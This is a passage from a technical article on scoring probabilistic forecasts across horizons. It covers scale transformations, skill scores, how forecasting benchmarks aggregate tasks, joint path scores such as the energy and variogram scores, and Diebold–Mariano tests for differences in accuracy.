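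Switching from the original scale to the log scale mostly preserved the models' order for a single outcome. The averages changed much more, because large countries and epidemic peaks dominate them on the original scale. Predicting further growth after a peak was penalized most heavily on the original scale, while missing the start of a new wave was penalized relatively more on the log scale. The Hub's own ensemble ranked first on both scales, but other models changed position. The ILM-EKF model, which tended to overshoot, did better on case forecasts on the log scale. The Hub's baseline did worse because it often gave substantial probability to zero, which is very far from the other possible values on a log scale. The two sets of averages also differed more at longer horizons.

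The log transformation does more to balance large and small countries than to balance horizons. Scores still rose considerably with the horizon on the log scale, as we would expect if errors in the growth rate accumulate. For a median forecast of 1,000 cases, the regressions fitted by Bosse and colleagues imply a typical score of about 180 cases at one week and 730 at four weeks, a fourfold increase. On the log scale, the typical scores are 0.27 and 0.76, nearly a threefold increase.

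Taking the logarithm of the CRPS, instead of the CRPS of the logarithms, gives an improper score. When Bosse and colleagues simulated outcomes whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster got the best logged CRPS by stating a standard deviation of 0.9.

The constant added to handle zeros is also a matter of judgement. Adding 0.001 instead of 1 would have given the smallest locations the most weight in the evaluation, while adding a very large constant would have been close to using no transformation. The method also can't handle quantities that are often negative, such as temperatures in Celsius or the random walk.

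### Dividing by a scale or by a benchmark's score

A simpler approach is to keep the CRPS and divide it by a measure of scale. *fev-bench* does this with pinball losses at nine quantile levels. For each series, it divides the loss by the average absolute change from one season to the next in the past data, such as from one January to the next. This makes losses for electricity demand and shop sales comparable. But the divisor is the same at every horizon, so long horizons still count more within each series.

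To balance the horizons, an evaluator needs a separate divisor for each. In the example, dividing by the true spreads of 1 and 4 changes the summed excess CRPS to 0.028 for A and 0.092 for B, so A wins. Nobody knows the true spreads in practice, but the evaluator can estimate typical ones from earlier data, for instance by using a simple benchmark's average CRPS at each horizon. If she fixes these divisors before the evaluation, they act as fixed weights and the average remains proper, but they may be out of date if the series has become calmer or more volatile.

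Many studies instead divide by the benchmark's score on the same outcomes, and often report one minus this ratio as a skill score. Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are generally improper because the divisor depends on the outcomes.

Suppose the outcome will be 1 or 3 with equal probability and the benchmark is a point forecast of 0, so its CRPS will be 1 or 3. Dividing a forecaster's CRPS by the benchmark's makes a mistake count three times as much when the outcome is 1. She therefore gets the lowest expected ratio by reporting a 75% probability of 1, although she knows it is 50%. This incentive fades as the evaluator averages over more cases before dividing, because each outcome then has less effect on the divisor. Bosse and colleagues note that most researchers consider skill scores largely unproblematic in practice.

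If the evaluator computes a ratio for each horizon, she can combine them with a geometric mean. For A and B, using the ideal forecast as the benchmark, the results are:

| Summary (lower is better) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Summed excess CRPS | 0.112 | **0.092** |
| The same, divided by the true spread | **0.028** | 0.092 |
| Summed excess scaled CRPS | **0.053** | 0.137 |
| Geometric mean of CRPS ratios | **1.024** | 1.078 |
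| Summed excess log score | **0.128** | 0.318 |

Ratios suit the CRPS, which has a true zero, but log scores allow only differences.

*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ratios at each horizon to test ways of turning point forecasts into distributions. For 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the researchers divided each method's CRPS by that of the usual normal distributions from a common software package, and took the geometric mean of the ratios over the series. They then averaged the skill scores over horizons of 1 to 12 months.

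Every method beat the benchmark on this average. The gains from GARCH, a model of changing volatility, ranged from 0.02% to 2.67%, depending on the point forecasts and how the researchers estimated the model. These gains came mainly from short horizons, and some GARCH versions did worse than the benchmark at long horizons. Averaging the raw CRPS would give long horizons more influence, so those versions could compare less favourably with the benchmark.

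### How forecasting benchmarks combine tasks

The large machine-learning benchmarks also take geometric means of ratios, but they average over the horizons within each task first. GIFT-Eval's evaluator computes one weighted quantile loss for all the steps of a task, then divides it by the loss of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. *fev-bench* does the same with its own scaled loss and reports one minus the geometric mean of these ratios over 100 tasks. *WhatIf-Bench* uses the same summary, relative to a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value.

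Long horizons usually dominate the average within a task because uncertainty grows with the horizon. Each task's ratio then counts once in the average across tasks, however many steps the task has.

Short tasks have most of the weight in GIFT-Eval's average. The benchmark uses many of its data sets at three forecast lengths, and the medium and long ones are 10 and 15 times the short one (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024, *GIFT-Eval*). For example, one data set might give tasks of 48, 480 and 720 steps. According to *t0*, 55 of the 97 tasks are short, 21 are medium and 21 are long. Each task counts equally in the geometric mean, so the short tasks have 57% of the weight.

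The first 48 steps matter much less in a 720-step task than on their own. They make up 7% of the steps, and if the data behaved like a random walk and the proportional error were the same at every step, they would contribute less than 2% of the task's excess CRPS. In an hourly forecast, a model could therefore lose its advantage in the first two days with little effect on its score for the full task.

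The balance between short and long tasks can affect a model's rank. *t0* reports that its model t0-alpha ranked 11th of 17 on the whole benchmark. It ranked 12th on the short tasks, 9th on the medium ones and 6th on the long ones, so it would probably have ranked higher on a benchmark with more long tasks. *fev-bench* uses one realistic forecast length for each data set, such as 168 hours for energy demand. This avoids counting a data set three times, but the horizons within each task still don't count equally.

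With a geometric mean, changing the baseline multiplies every model's result by the same factor, so it can't change the ranking. *fev-bench* limits the ratios to between 0.01 and 100, and when a ratio reaches either limit, the ranking may depend on the baseline. The limits are still needed because a single ratio of zero would otherwise make the whole mean zero. With 100 tasks, a ratio of 0.01 on one task lowers the geometric mean by only 4.5% compared with a ratio of 1.

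*fev-bench* also reports each model's *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that it wins, counted over all tasks. This measure ignores the size of the differences, and it can reverse the order. For three models in the middle of the table, the two summaries give opposite rankings:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | **73.3%** | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
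| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | **41.5%** |

TabPFN-TS won less often than FlowState but had a lower error relative to the baseline, so its advantage where it did well must have been larger than its losses elsewhere. Chronos-2 led on both measures.

### Ranks and ratios on short test sets

Win rates and ranks don't use the size of the scores, so they avoid the problem of scale. But Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* that these measures can favour a wrong model when each test set is short, and that adding more series doesn't help.

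They drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and compared two forecasts. One was the true distribution, and the other was a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.85, which is too narrow. They scored both on 100,000 test sets of 4, 28 or 100 outcomes. The average score over all test sets always favoured the true model, whether they used the CRPS or the pinball loss at the 90% or 99% quantile. The share of test sets that the true model won, which follows from its average rank, was:

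| Outcomes per test set | CRPS | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 41% | 9% |
| 28 | 69% | 62% | 42% |
| 100 | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The ranking by CRPS was correct at every length. The ranking by the 99% quantile was wrong with both 4 and 28 outcomes, and the ranking by the 90% quantile was wrong with 4.

We can see why from the 99% quantile, which is 2.33 for the true model and 1.98 for the narrow one. When an outcome is below 1.98, the narrow model has the smaller loss because its quantile is closer. All four outcomes are below 1.98 in about 91% of the test sets, so the narrow model wins about that often. When an outcome is far above both quantiles, the narrow model loses by much more than it usually wins by, but that still counts as only one defeat. This problem affects the CRPS less because the CRPS also includes the quantile levels where large losses are common.

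Ratios have a milder version of the same weakness. This table shows the geometric mean of the narrow model's score divided by the true model's, so a value below 1 favours the wrong model:

| Outcomes per test set | CRPS | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.934 |
| 28 | 1.005 | 1.014 | 1.024 |
| 100 | 1.006 | 1.018 | 1.061 |

With four outcomes, even the CRPS ratio picks the wrong model, although its ranking was correct. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the scores, which reduces the influence of the occasional test set with a very large loss, where the narrow model does worst. The problem shrinks as the test sets get longer, because each average score gets closer to its expected value.

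Corani and colleagues found the same pattern in real sales data when they compared two models of daily demand on 30,490 series from the M5 competition. The Poisson model assumes that the variance equals the mean, and the negative binomial model allows larger spikes in demand. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson model had the better average rank at every test length up to the maximum of 28 days. The negative binomial had the better average scaled score at every length, with each of three divisors. The true model is unknown, but previous research on sporadic demand supports the negative binomial. At the 97.5% quantile, the better average rank switched from the Poisson model to the negative binomial once the test sets were long enough. On the CRPS, the negative binomial did better under all the methods.

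They recommend averaging scaled scores and checking the result with at least two divisors. This advice conflicts with computing a separate ratio at each horizon and then averaging over horizons. An evaluator with forecasts from four origins at twelve horizons can pool the 48 scores and compute one ratio, but the long horizons will dominate it. If she computes twelve ratios to balance the horizons, each rests on only four outcomes, the sample size at which the CRPS ratio failed. The ratios of Zaborowski and colleagues rest on twelve outcomes each, so small differences between their methods deserve some caution.

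The evaluator can avoid this conflict by computing the divisors from earlier data and keeping them fixed. These divisors can balance the horizons, and the final step is still an ordinary average of scores.

### When long horizons should count more

All these remedies are appropriate only when a 10% error should count the same everywhere, which isn't always the case. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, a locally scale invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so each person in a small county would count for more than each person in a large one. Proponents of the weighted interval score have likewise argued that forecasts for places with many cases should count more, because they matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues reply that officials may particularly want to know when cases will start to rise from a low level, and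 such rises have little effect on an average of absolute errors.

If a company pays a fixed amount for each unit by which its forecast misses, it should average the scores over horizons in those units. B's average CRPS over the two horizons is 1.456 and A's is 1.466, so B is slightly better for a company whose costs are proportional to the CRPS. Rescaling the scores would lead that company to choose A instead.

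It is also only for proportional errors that the CRPS leans towards long horizons. Suppose a forecaster's centre is wrong by one unit at both horizons, while her spread is correct:

| Excess score | 1 step ($\sigma=1$) | 16 steps ($\sigma=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CRPS | 0.271 | 0.070 |
| Log score | 0.500 | 0.031 |

When the forecast mean is wrong by the same absolute amount at a short and a long horizon, the CRPS counts the short horizon more, and the log score does so even more strongly. An error of one unit matters less when the outcome is more uncertain, because the outcome will often fall on the same side as the error. Squared error gives equal weight to equal absolute errors in the mean, the log score gives equal weight to equal proportional errors, and the CRPS lies between them. No score weights all horizons equally for both kinds of error.

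A user whose costs are proportional to the absolute error at each horizon may still not want the weights that the CRPS implies. A shop that orders stock sixteen weeks ahead may be able to change the order later, so an error in the early forecast could cost less per unit than an error in the last one. The CRPS depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so the shop has to account for this difference in the weights $w_h$.

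## Scoring the whole path instead of each horizon

An average of marginal scores, however it is weighted, evaluates each horizon's distribution separately and ignores how the horizons depend on each other. Suppose a forecaster simulates 1,000 paths of a random walk, then shuffles the 1,000 values between the paths, separately at each horizon. Each horizon keeps the same values, so every marginal score stays the same, but the shuffled paths jump too much between horizons to resemble a random walk.

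This matters to anyone who needs a quantity that depends on several steps. If a shop's weekly demand follows the random walk, demand differs from its current level by $\varepsilon_1$ next week and by $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ the week after. The two-week total therefore differs from twice the current level by $2\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, which has variance $4+1=5$. After shuffling, the two weeks are independent, so their variances of 1 and 2 add to only 3. A 90% interval computed from the shuffled paths would contain the actual total 80% of the time for two weeks, and only 38% of the time for sixteen weeks.

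The shuffled forecast is further off for other events. The true chance that the walk stays above its current value for all of the next sixteen steps is 14%, but in the shuffled forecast it is 1 in 65,536, because each step is like a separate coin toss.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that marginal distributions can't determine the probabilities of such events. The same marginals allow the two-week total to have any variance from 0.17 (if the two weeks always move in opposite directions) to 5.83 (if they always move together). Marginal forecasts are enough when each step has its own decision, such as setting a separate alarm level for a furnace's temperature each minute.

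### The joint predictive likelihood

The *joint predictive likelihood* is the density that a forecast assigns to the whole observed path. By the chain rule of probability, it is a product of one-step densities:

$$f(y_{t+1},\dots,y_{t+H})=\prod_{h=1}^{H}f(y_{t+h}\mid y_{t+1},\dots,y_{t+h-1}).$$

Each factor is the density of one outcome given the earlier outcomes on the path. These conditional densities follow from the joint distribution the forecaster issued at time $t$, so she doesn't have to issue anything later. The joint log score is minus the logarithm of the product.

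In the random walk, each outcome is normal around the previous one with variance 1, so each factor adds 1.419 to the ideal forecaster's expected score. Her joint log score for two steps is 2.838. Her two marginal log scores, 1.419 and 1.766, add up to 3.184 before rounding. The difference of 0.347 is the *mutual information* between the two steps,

$$I=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{f(y_{t+1},y_{t+2})}{f(y_{t+1})\,f(y_{t+2})}\right],$$

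where the expectation is over the true joint distribution. It measures how much the first outcome helps to predict the second, and it is zero only if they are independent. For two normal variables with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$, and here $\rho^2=\tfrac12$.

The shuffled forecast's joint density is the product of its marginals, so its joint log score is 3.184 and its excess equals the mutual information. For $H$ steps of the random walk the excess is $\tfrac12\log(H!)$, which is 1.59 at four steps and 15.3 at sixteen.

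Joint and marginal scores also treat missing information differently. Over four steps, the sum of the late-data forecaster's marginal log scores is 0.805 worse than the ideal forecaster's, because not knowing $y_t$ hurts her at every horizon. Her joint log score is only 0.347 worse. Once $y_{t+1}$ is known, her conditional densities for the later steps are the same as the ideal forecaster's, so the joint score counts the missing value once. This can change a ranking:

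| Forecast over four steps | Sum of marginal log scores | Joint log score |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 7.265 | 5.676 |
| Ideal, shuffled | **7.265** | 7.265 |
| Late-data | 8.070 | **6.022** |

The bold figures mark the better of the two imperfect forecasts.

The joint log score is also the same whether we score the path of changes or the path of cumulative totals, because the changes determine the totals and converting one to the other doesn't stretch or compress the density. The ideal forecaster therefore scores 2.838 for two steps either way.

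A good joint score doesn't guarantee good forecasts at long horizons. Suppose a series moves 10% of the way back to zero at each step, plus standard normal noise, but the forecaster treats it as a random walk. One step ahead she is nearly right, with an average excess log score of 0.026. Each further step adds another 0.026 to the excess in her joint log score. Her marginal forecast sixteen steps ahead is much worse, with an excess of 0.341, because her variance is 16 and the true one is about 5. The marginal score is the right one to use for someone who cares only about that horizon.

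### Why the average at a longer horizon is not a Bayes factor

As Pajor and colleagues note, summed log scores give a Bayes factor only for one-step forecasts, whose densities multiply to the density of all the data. With $h=2$, the forecasts from times $T$ and $T+1$ have the densities

$$p(y_{T+2}\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\quad\text{and}\quad p(y_{T+3}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T+1}).$$

The two-step predictive density from origin $T+1$ uses $y_{T+1}$, which the one from origin $T$ doesn't, but it doesn't use $y_{T+2}$. The product of the two is therefore generally not the density that the model gives to any set of outcomes. The ratio of two models' predictive likelihoods at a single origin can still be interpreted. It is the factor by which the odds between the models at that origin would change for someone who then learned only the outcome $h$ steps later.

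To get an overall measure with a Bayesian interpretation, Pajor and colleagues add the evidence that arrives between origins. For models A and B, a training sample ending at $T$ and a forecast made $s$ steps later, the log of their Bayes factor is

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{p(y_{T+s+h}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T+s},A)}{p(y_{T+s+h}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T+s},B)}}_{\text{forecasting}}+\underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{s}\log\frac{p(y_{T+l}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T+l-1},A)}{p(y_{T+l}\mid y_1,\dots,y_{T+l-1},B)}}_{\text{updating}}.$$

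Averaging this over $s$ turns the forecasting part into the usual difference in average $h$-step log predictive likelihoods. The updating part measures how one-step forecasts have changed the odds since $T$.

The two parts can favour different models. In one of their hypothetical examples, the odds start at 2 to 1 for A. The $h$-step outcomes from four origins multiply the odds by 0.1, 0.01, 1,000 and 10, a geometric mean of 1.78, which favours A. But each new observation between origins divides the odds by 10, so the updating part multiplies them by 0.032 on average. Multiplying the starting odds by both averages gives average odds of 0.11, or about 9 to 1 for B.

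Pajor and colleagues also simulated two systems of three related series, using 175 observations for training and the last 100 for evaluation. In the first system, volatility was constant, and the true model had the best average log score one to four steps ahead. At five to eight steps, a model with changing volatility was ahead by 0.001 to 0.002 per forecast. In the second system, volatility changed, and a different wrong model led at four to six steps, by at most 0.010. When they added the updating part, the true model came first at every horizon in both systems.

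The true distribution has the best expected log score at every horizon, so the true model can lose only because its parameters are estimated or the sample is limited. Both apply here, and the margins are small. The combined measure also depends little on long-horizon performance, because each average contains about 50 one-step terms for every $h$-step term and the updating part dominates. In the first system, the true model's lead over its closest rival at eight steps was 0.218, made up of 0.220 from updating and −0.002 from forecasting. The combined measure is useful for deciding which model is true, but the forecasting part is more useful to someone who needs an eight-step forecast.

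### Likelihoods for chosen variables and horizons

Economic models usually forecast many variables together, but a central bank may care only about growth and inflation, or about inflation two years ahead. Warne and colleagues showed in 2013 how to compute the predictive likelihood for any such selection by treating every outcome outside it as missing data. The selected variables can differ from one horizon to the next.

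For linear models with normal shocks, they use a Kalman filter, which updates the mean and variance of the forecast after each observation. If an observation is missing, the filter skips the update and the uncertainty grows. In the random walk, treating $y_{t+1}$ as missing gives the marginal two-step forecast of $y_{t+2}$, which has a variance of 2. Including $y_{t+1}$ gives two successive one-step forecasts, each with a variance of 1, and multiplying their densities gives the joint likelihood.

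Warne and colleagues then average over posterior draws. A joint likelihood requires averaging the density of the whole path, because multiplying separate averages for each horizon would lose the dependence that comes from uncertain parameters. For example, if a forecaster estimates a random walk's drift from four steps, her errors for the next two changes have a correlation of 0.2, because both include the same drift error.

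Warne, Coenen and Christoffel (2017), in *Marginalized Predictive Likelihood Comparisons of Linear Gaussian State-Space Models*, applied the method to euro-area forecasts from 1999 to 2011. They compared four models:

- a DSGE model, which derives the economy's behaviour from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions
- a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts each variable from past values of all of them
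- a hybrid of the two, called a DSGE-VAR
- a random walk for all the variables.

The BVAR generally forecast best, but its forecasts got much worse when the Great Recession began. The decline was especially clear for GDP at longer horizons, where the DSGE model and the hybrid did better. A single joint likelihood for all variables and horizons would not have shown where the BVAR was weak.

### The energy score

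The joint log score needs a density for the whole path, which is hard to estimate from simulated draws, especially over many horizons. The energy score needs only the paths themselves. It is the distance form of the CRPS with whole paths in place of single values:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

Here $y$ is the observed path, $X$ and $X'$ are independent paths from the forecast, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences over horizons. With one horizon, the energy score is the CRPS. It is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean. However, *MUNDO* (2026), a paper on a generative model for adding finer time detail to data, notes that the score can be poor at detecting wrong dependence when samples are limited and there are many dimensions.

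*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives an example with two variables. If their true correlation is −0.8 and the forecaster states 0.3, the energy score changes by only 5%. For normal distributions with the correct marginals, the same mistake adds 0.826 to the expected joint log score, so the geometric mean of the joint density ratio is 2.3 in favor of the correct forecast.

Squaring the distance in the first term shows why. The expected squared distance from a forecast path to the outcome is the sum of the expected squared distances at each horizon, so it is the same however the forecaster links the horizons. The energy score uses the unsquared distance, which dependence between horizons does affect, but usually only a little.

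The *variogram score* concentrates on dependence instead. For each pair of horizons, it compares the expected size of the difference between them with the difference that occurred:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Bigr)^2.$$

The evaluator chooses the variogram score's weights $w_{ij}$ and power $p$. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander and Coulon, 2021) found that the variogram score with $p=0.5$ distinguished forecasts better than the energy score and two other variogram scores in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates.

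The random walk shows what each score misses. These are expected scores over two steps, with $p=0.5$ and a weight of 1 for the variogram score:

| Forecast | Joint log score | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.838 | 1.041 | 0.122 |
| Ideal, shuffled | 3.184 | 1.061 | 0.189 |
| Late-data | 3.184 | 1.327 | 0.122 |

The joint log score rates the two imperfect forecasts equally. Shuffling raises the energy score by only 2%, while late data raise it by 27%. The variogram score detects shuffling better but misses late data. It rates the late-data forecaster as highly as the ideal one, because both have the right distribution for the change between the two steps. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* warns that the variogram score can't detect a constant bias for the same reason, and recommends using several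 scores together.

An evaluator can test whether a forecaster's stated dependence helps by removing it and scoring the forecast again. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) does this for dependence between variables. It keeps each variable's variance fixed, replaces the learned correlations with zeros, and recomputes the joint log score, the energy score and the variogram score. The same test works for dependence between horizons. Because both versions have the same marginals, any difference in score comes from the dependence.

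### Comparing paths of point forecasts

Point forecasts also form paths, and their errors at different horizons can be related. Martinez (2017), in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, collects the errors from each origin into one vector $U_t$ and averages their products over the $N$ origins:

$$\hat\Phi=\frac1N\sum_t U_tU_t'.$$

The diagonal of this matrix contains the mean squared error at each horizon, and the other entries measure how errors at different horizons move together. In 1993, Clements and Hendry proposed measuring accuracy by the determinant, which summarises the matrix in one number. Martinez derives a comparison from the determinant by treating a joint density of the errors as the loss function. The evaluator chooses this density, usually a normal one, and applies it to both forecasters. The average log likelihood ratio between the forecasters is then half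 the difference between their log determinants.

For two horizons, the determinant is the first mean squared error multiplied by the mean squared error that remains at the second horizon after using the first error to predict the second. Suppose forecasters A and B both have mean squared errors of 1 and 2, but A's errors have a covariance of 1 while B's are uncorrelated. A's determinant is $1\times2-1^2=1$ and B's is 2, so A ranks first although their RMSEs are equal. This ranking suits a user who will revise the forecast after the first outcome, since A's first error helps to correct the second, but not a shop that must order for both weeks at once, because A's error for the total has variance 5 and B's has variance 3.

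Martinez also allows a different weight for each horizon. Each weight applies to the error that remains after accounting for earlier horizons, so it has a different meaning from the weights $w_h$ in an average of marginal scores. The determinant is zero if there are fewer origins than entries in the error vector, so comparing three variables over eight quarters requires at least 24 origins.

In simulations, Martinez's comparison was worse than existing methods at detecting differences in bias but much better at detecting differences in variance and in how errors develop over time. He then compared the Greenbook, the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policy meetings, with four DSGE models. The Greenbook was best for inflation on both point and path measures. For interest rates, its point forecasts were clearly better, but the DSGE models added value in forecasting the path,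 even after he accounted for differences between the Greenbook's and the models' estimates of the current quarter.

### When a forecaster issues only quantiles

None of these path scores for distributions can be applied to a forecast that gives only quantiles at each step, because such a forecast doesn't specify a joint distribution. Most leading foundation models for time series, which are trained on many data sets so that they can forecast new ones, produce only these marginal quantiles, according to *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

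An evaluator can still build paths from the quantiles by adding a *copula*, a joint distribution for the quantile levels at which the outcomes fall. One option is to draw a separate level for each step, which makes the steps independent, as in the shuffled paths. Another is to use the same level at every step, so that a path at the 90% quantile tomorrow stays there throughout. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that sets the correlations from the series' past. In each case, the score measures the model and the added copula together.

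Yao and colleagues tested this on 94 tasks from fev-bench. Their benchmark combines energy and variogram scores with the CRPS of the path's total, its maximum and the time it first crosses a threshold. Their model, PathFM, generates whole paths and had the best path skill score, 0.546. Google's TimesFM-3 issues only quantiles. It scored 0.545 with a copula whose correlations were estimated from each series' history, and the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3's score varied with the copula, so a poor choice by the evaluator could have made the model look worse.

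Generating whole paths doesn't guarantee a good path score either. Sundial, which also generates whole paths, had the worst path score and the worst marginal scores of the nine models listed. To measure the value of PathFM's learned dependence separately from its marginals, Yao and colleagues kept its values at every step but rearranged them into new paths using correlations from the history. The original paths scored significantly better.

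Organisers who need only one path quantity can avoid the problem by asking for its distribution directly. If a shop asks for quantiles of total demand over two weeks, as well as quantiles for each week, it can score the total with the pinball loss without knowing how the forecaster modelled the dependence between the weeks.

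## Testing whether a difference in average scores is real

PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 on the path scores was 0.001, which could easily be luck. Two equally good forecasters will almost always have different average scores on a finite sample, so one will appear better. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) imagines two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. Diebold asks whether the survey, which did better in this sample, is "truly superior or merely lucky".

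### The paired comparison

The usual way to answer this is the Diebold–Mariano test, which dates from 1995. For each origin $t$, we subtract forecaster A's score from forecaster B's on the same outcome, so that a positive difference favours A. We then average the $n$ differences and divide by the standard error of that average:

$$d_t=S_{B,t}-S_{A,t},\qquad \bar d=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n d_t,\qquad t\text{-statistic}=\frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)}.$$

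If the two forecasters have the same expected score, the t-statistic is approximately standard normal in a large sample. It then falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of samples, so a value outside that range is called significant at the 5% level.

Taking differences first removes the luck both forecasters share. For the random walk at one step, the log scores of the ideal and late-data forecasters each have a variance of 0.5. The difference would have a variance of 1 if we scored them on separate outcomes, but its variance is 0.5 on the same outcomes because a large step usually worsens both scores.

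The test uses only the differences in score, so it works for forecasts from surveys or expert judgement as well as from models. It assumes that the differences have a constant mean, a finite variance, and correlations that depend only on how far apart in time they are. Diebold notes that the differences can meet these conditions even when the scores themselves don't, because a disturbance that affects both forecasters' scores equally cancels out. He also stresses that the test compares forecasts, not models. Someone who wants to know which of two models is true should use all the data, for example through a Bayes factor.

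Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, apply the same idea to log scores, including those of Bayesian forecasts. With equal weights, the average difference estimates how much closer one forecast is to the true density in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, point out that this doesn't require knowing the true density, because its entropy cancels. But multiplying the log score by a weight $w(y)$ that varies with the outcome makes it improper, since a forecaster then does best by moving probability towards the outcomes with the most weight.

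### Overlapping forecasts

The simplest standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt n$. It is correct if they are uncorrelated, but forecasts several steps ahead usually overlap. In the random walk, the error of the ideal four-step forecast from origin $t$ is

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}+\varepsilon_{t+3}+\varepsilon_{t+4}.$$

The error from the next origin drops $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and adds $\varepsilon_{t+5}$. The two errors share three of their four shocks, so their correlation is 3/4. The correlation falls to 1/2 for errors two origins apart, 1/4 for three and zero for four.

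If the score differences have these correlations too, the variance of their average for horizon $h$ is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma_0}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac kh\right)\right]=\frac{h\,\gamma_0}{n},$$

where $\gamma_0$ is the variance of one difference. This is $h$ times the simple formula, so the standard error is $\sqrt h$ times as large.

For example, suppose a forecaster of the random walk states the correct spread, but her mean is one unit too high at every horizon. Her log score minus the ideal forecaster's is a linear function of the ideal forecast's error, so the differences have exactly the correlations above. With 144 monthly origins, and ignoring sampling variation, the results are:

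| Horizon | Mean difference | Standard deviation of one difference | t, ignoring overlap | t, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.500 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 steps | 0.125 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 steps | 0.031 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

At four steps, the correction turns apparently strong evidence into weak evidence, because the 144 overlapping forecasts carry only about as much information as 36 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would find a significant difference between two equally good forecasters about 33% of the time instead of 5%.

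The factor isn't always $h$. The difference in score between the ideal forecaster and the overconfident one, who states a variance of 1 at every horizon, depends on the squared error. At four steps, these differences have correlations of 9/16, 1/4 and 1/16 at lags one to three, so the variance of their average rises by a factor of 2.75 rather than 4. The evaluator should therefore estimate the correlations from the score differences.

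Diebold and Mariano added the first $h-1$ estimated autocovariances $\hat\gamma_k$, which measure how differences $k$ origins apart move together:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)^2=\frac1n\left(\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right).$$

Under squared error, the errors of an optimal $h$-step forecast are uncorrelated once they are $h$ or more origins apart (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*). In small samples, however, estimates of the long-run variance of the score difference that rely on this cutoff are often negative for forecasts several steps ahead (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017, *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*).

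A common solution is to multiply the autocovariances by Bartlett weights, which fall linearly with the lag and keep the estimate from being negative. But these weights also shrink real correlations. In the four-step example, weights of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would give a factor of 2.75 instead of 4, and a t-statistic of 1.8 instead of 1.5. Including more lags reduces this bias but makes the estimate noisier. Coroneo and Iacone describe methods that allow for the noise with stricter critical values. One version estimates the variance from the $m$ lowest frequencies in the differences and uses Student's $t$ distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m=4$, the critical value is 2.31 instead of 1.96.

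Simple benchmarks can cause correlations that last much longer than the overlap. Coroneo and Iacone compare a forecast of euro-area inflation from a simple autoregression with a constant forecast of 2%. Because inflation can stay far from 2% for years, the constant forecast's errors are highly persistent. The test doesn't find a significant difference even at short horizons, where the constant forecast is less accurate. It can therefore be harder to show that a forecast beats a poor benchmark than a good one. With even stronger persistence, the test instead often finds differences that don't exist. A plot of the differences over time is a useful first check for both problems.

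### Testing several horizons

Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good forecasters at 23 horizons, testing each horizon at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 69%. Tests at neighbouring horizons are correlated, which lowers this chance, but it remains well above 5%. To identify the horizons at which two forecasters differ, she can divide the 5% equally among the 23 tests, so each t-statistic must exceed about 3.07 in absolute value.

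Quaedvlieg instead tests all the horizons together. Let $\mu_h$ be the expected score difference at horizon $h$, again positive when A is better. Uniform superiority and superiority on average then become two claims about A:

$$\text{better at every horizon: }\min_h\mu_h>0,\qquad \text{better on average: }\sum_h w_h\mu_h>0.$$

For the first, the statistic is the smallest of the t-statistics at the separate horizons. For the second, we take the weighted average of the differences across horizons at each origin, $\sum_h w_h d_{t,h}$, and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to that single series. Its standard error includes the correlations between horizons, which we would ignore if we counted 144 origins and four horizons as 576 independent cases.

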